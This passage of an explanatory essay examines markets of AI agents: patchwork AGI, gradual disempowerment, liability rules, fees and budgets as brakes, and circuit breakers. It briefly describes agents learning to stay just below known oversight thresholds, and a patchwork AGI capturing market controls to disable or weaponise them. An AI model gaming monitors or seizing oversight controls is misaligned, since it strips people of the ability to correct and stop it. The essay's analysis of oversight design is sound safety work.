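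The idea of comprehensive AI services is reassuring because a translation service doesn't need long-term aims, and its customers can replace it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) takes the idea seriously but questions many of its conclusions. The Hayek machine is one reason for doubt, because its programs had very limited tasks but still pursued a goal together once a single reward funded them all.

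Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability alone. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth compile a financial report. Developers who test each agent separately could miss what the group can do. To detect a patchwork AGI, overseers would watch for groups that regularly solve tasks no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information.

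They nevertheless suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one, because an overseer can record and regulate transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single AI is hard to inspect. Hayek's point about unknown purposes limits this advantage. An overseer with a complete record of a million translations still wouldn't know from it what the buyer will do with them. Tomašev and colleagues also expect several layers of safeguards to work well together only if they mostly fail for different reasons. Agents built on the same model could share a flaw, and an AI overseer built on that model could have it too.

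A wrong goal affects everything a single powerful system does, while one agent's wrong goal may do little damage in a market. But nobody can retrain a market, whereas developers of a single system know what to test and switch off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the economy could stop serving people even without a wrong goal or a group agent. Today's economy mostly serves people because they have money to spend, which they mostly earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses will produce for whoever has it instead.

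Suppose people spend $70 on energy and AI-run businesses spend $30, and 100 units are for sale. The price is $1 per unit, and people get 70 units. If the businesses' spending grows to $630 while people still spend $70, the price rises to $7 and people get only 10 units. If the supply also grows tenfold, the price falls to 70 cents and people get 100 units, which is more than the original 70 but only a tenth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call a smaller share of a richer economy relative disempowerment, and use absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs.

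Nobody in this example plots against people, and every market clears. The result follows from Hayek's own description of the market as having no ends of its own, since such a market serves the ends of those who can pay. It also assumes that governments do not tax AI-run businesses and pay people an income, though they could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to step in.

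### Who is responsible for what a market does

If a market isn't an agent, nobody can blame it or sue it. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a precedent for groups of AI agents, since courts can hold a firm liable instead of its employees. The precedent fits a company that runs an internal market, because the company made the rules and has assets. It doesn't transfer easily to a group of agents with different owners, because the agents may have traded only once, with no shared assets and nobody who can answer for all of them.

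They also propose measures that don't need a group agent. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of trades. Agents would deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. Deposits alone may not cover the damage. If 20 agents in a chain each deposit $10 and together cause $1,000 of damage, the victim can recover at most $200 from the deposits. Insurance could cover the rest, and higher premiums for riskier agents would give owners a reason to use safer ones.

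Even with a full log, someone still has to decide who should have known better. In the translation example, the buyer knew the purpose from the start and an agent that sold scanning couldn't have known it, so responsibility for the purpose belongs mainly with whoever offered the reward. Owners remain responsible for how their agents did the work, and the marketplace's operator is responsible for rules that made harm likely.

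List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or if someone has agreed to take over their liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the moral agency requirement too onerous because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only if there are already good rules for when a group is responsible. Such rules are largely missing for a market of AI agents with different owners.

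### Budgets and fees as a brake

People can use money to slow agents down in several ways. Tomašev and colleagues propose small charges on transactions between agents to discourage spam and very rapid trading, and larger charges for harm to others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of it duplicated existing text, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

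A fee does little to slow a buyer who is willing to pay more. In the translation example, a fee of 2 cents per document cuts the agents' pay at the 12-cent rate from $1.20 to $1.00 an hour. Only 5,000 agents then take part, and the job takes 20 hours instead of 14.3. But the buyer can restore the original speed by paying 14 cents per document, which adds $20,000 to the bill. If too much activity would be disastrous, a fixed limit is safer than a fee, for the reason Weitzman gave for setting quantities instead of prices.

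Cutting off the money can also take time to stop the agents. Suppose 1,000 agents hold 100 credits each, and the company that issues the credits stops issuing more. Trades between agents don't reduce the total number of credits. If each agent pays the company 5 credits an hour for computing, the agents can keep going for 20 hours on average. If computing is free, they can keep going indefinitely. The company can stop them at once by turning off the processors, but that would be a command rather than a use of prices.

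In an open marketplace, no single owner can turn everything off. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore build in circuit breakers. At the first sign of trouble, these would raise fees or limit requests for particular agents, and in an emergency they would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem. Agents may learn to stay just below any threshold they know about, so overseers would keep some triggers secret.

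People can't check every transaction. Base handled 11.6 million x402 payments in one 30-day period, or about 4.5 a second. If each check took a minute, about 270 people would have to be checking at all times. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so agents without them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certifying safe agents so that they can charge more, which works only if customers will pay extra or a regulator requires the certificate.

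A way to stop the whole market also gives power to whoever controls it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the controls and then disable them or use them as a weapon. They want several independent bodies with authority to intervene. Those bodies would need to agree beforehand whether one of them can order a halt alone. A single captured body could shut the market down if it can act alone, or keep it running if all of them have to agree.
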